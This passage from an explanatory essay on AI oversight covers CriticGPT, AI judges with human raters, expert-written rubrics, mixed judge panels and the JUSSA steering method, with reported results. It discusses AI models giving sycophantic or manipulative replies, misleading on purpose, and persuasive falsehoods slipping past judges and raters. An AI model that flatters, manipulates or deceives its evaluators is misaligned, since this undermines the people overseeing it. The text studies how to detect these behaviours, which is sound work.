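CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and made trivial complaints, and longer critiques contained more of both. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some and less often added their own. Together, the contractors and the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms, which requires enough domain knowledge to see that an objection is wrong.

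For the café reply, a critic might write, "The clause on page nine forbids alcohol, and the reply doesn't mention it." A generalist can check that against the lease. If the critic writes that the reply's warmth is manipulative, the rater has nothing comparable to check and may accept a well-phrased opinion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

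### Dividing the work with an AI judge

An AI judge can rate far more outputs than people can, so a developer might reserve human raters for the cases it finds hard. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI judge searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. If that share was 62% or less, the sentence went to human raters. The researchers had recruited these raters online without testing their skill at checking facts.

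| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI judge, with people rating the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | About 85% (calculated) |

The raters were less accurate than the AI judge overall but more accurate where its confidence was low. When they saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted passages, their accuracy improved if the AI was right and didn't fall if it was wrong. But as raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that suggested an answer made them less accurate. A developer would have to keep testing whether its assistance still improves raters' accuracy.

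Under this division of labour, persuasive falsehoods could escape human review. The AI judge was right on about 92% of the sentences where it was confident, which leaves roughly 125 errors that no person would review. A well-written falsehood that the AI judge accepts 50 times out of 50 would be among them. Developers should therefore also have people review a random sample of the confident verdicts.

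### Experts who write the rubric

Searching the web does not settle whether a reply is dismissive. For such judgements, a few interpretive experts could write a rubric, a set of scoring rules with examples, and an AI judge could apply it to every output. The work might go like this:

1. The experts describe each fault as something visible in the text. "Dismisses feelings" might become "treats the user's trouble as something that happens to everyone".
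2. They score a few hundred replies independently, then rewrite or drop the questions on which they disagree.
3. The AI judge scores replies that did not serve as examples in the rubric, and the developer compares its scores with the experts' separately for each question.
4. The AI judge takes over only the questions on which it does well.
5. The experts keep checking a random sample, including replies that the AI judge passed.

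The separate comparison is necessary because an average can hide a serious weakness. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the AI judge that matched communication experts well overall did poorly at recognising when emotions were dismissed. A mistake in a rubric also affects every output judged with it. For example, criteria for social harmony rewarded assistants for leaving factual errors uncorrected. Domain experts should therefore read a rubric before an AI judge applies it to advice on drug doses or leases.

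A clean sample is less reassuring than it looks. If experts check *n* randomly chosen replies and find no faults, the true rate of faults could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / *n*.

Suppose an AI judge classifies 95,000 replies as free of manipulation, and experts read 300 of them and find none that are manipulative. 1% of the replies, or 950, could still be manipulative, and the number could be higher if the experts don't always recognise manipulation when they read it.

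AI judges also have weaknesses. Khan and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, were overconfident, and sometimes relied on unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Those were older models, but a developer with no interpretive training can easily test a new one for length and position bias by padding one of two answers or swapping their order.

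Using several AI judges helps only if they differ. In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of seven copies of one model discussed a debate, with about half of them instructed to start from a false belief. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

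### A more honest answer for comparison

A rater who sees only one answer may not notice what it leaves out. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), a method that gives an AI judge a second, more honest answer from the same model.

The method uses a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. The researchers asked a small model, Gemma, to comment on a poem. In one version of the request, the user asked for objectivity, and in the other the user said, "I really like the poem." The researchers needed only this one example to adjust the vector until the model was likely to give its objective answer even to the user who liked the poem. They then used the vector to produce an alternative to each new answer. The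 AI judge read and scored both, but the researchers used only the original answer's score.

The test covered 300 poems. The judge succeeded if it gave the answer for the user who liked the poem a higher sycophancy score than the objective answer.

| What the AI judge saw | Ranked correctly | Tied | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| Each answer with its steered alternative | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
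| Both original answers side by side | 88.7% | 0% | 11.3% |

Many of the judge's failures with single answers were ties. If we count a tie as half a success, its accuracy rose from about 71% to 87% with the steered alternatives, nearly as high as when it saw both original answers. The method also made several kinds of manipulation easier to detect, especially false suggestions that everyone agrees.

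The alternatives also raised the scores of the objective answers, though by less. A developer that flagged every answer above a fixed score would therefore get more false alarms unless it raised the threshold. The answers came from a small model whose prompts invited dishonesty, and a model wrote the questions about manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether JUSSA works on manipulation that no prompt asked for.

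Steering also can't supply a fact the model missed. If the café assistant missed page nine, its "honest" alternative will leave it out too, and the judge may be reassured because the two answers are similar. The opposite error can happen with an excellent poem, because a vector that merely makes the model harsher would make deserved praise look like flattery. Somebody who knows poetry should check a sample of the alternatives before anyone treats them as honest.

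The researchers did not show the pairs to people, but doing so might help generalists. If one reply praises the café plan and the other mentions a clause about alcohol, the rater can investigate that difference without having to sense from the tone that something is missing.

### Matching the support to the judgement

The choice of support depends mostly on whether a rater can check what the supporting model points out.

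| Judgement | Support worth trying | Expertise still needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer omit or misstate something in a document? | A critique, or a debate with verified quotations | Careful reading, plus a domain expert if the meaning is disputed |
| Is a specialist claim true? | A critique with sources | A domain expert who can reject a plausible but false objection |
| Is the tone dismissive or cold? | An AI judge with a rubric | Interpretive experts to write and audit the rubric, and people like the users to say how replies feel |
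| Is the praise sycophantic? | A steered alternative | A domain expert to say how good the work is |
| Is an emotional appeal manipulative? | A rubric to find the appeal and a critique to test its facts | Interpretive experts for the wording and domain experts for the facts |
| Did the model mislead on purpose? | A critique that cites logs or reasoning text | Someone who can tell what the record supports |

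The suggestions for tone, manipulation and intent are extrapolations, because the experiments on debate and critiques with human raters dealt with facts and code. Support might also change which raters are worth hiring. A generalist may do as well as a property lawyer if a critic finds the lease clause, but the lawyer's advantage may grow if the critic raises ten objections and nine are spurious.

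A developer could test how much critiques help generalists, interpretive experts and domain experts by giving each group the same outputs with planted faults, once without help and once with critiques. Some of the critiques should be persuasive but wrong, to show whether the raters check them or just agree.
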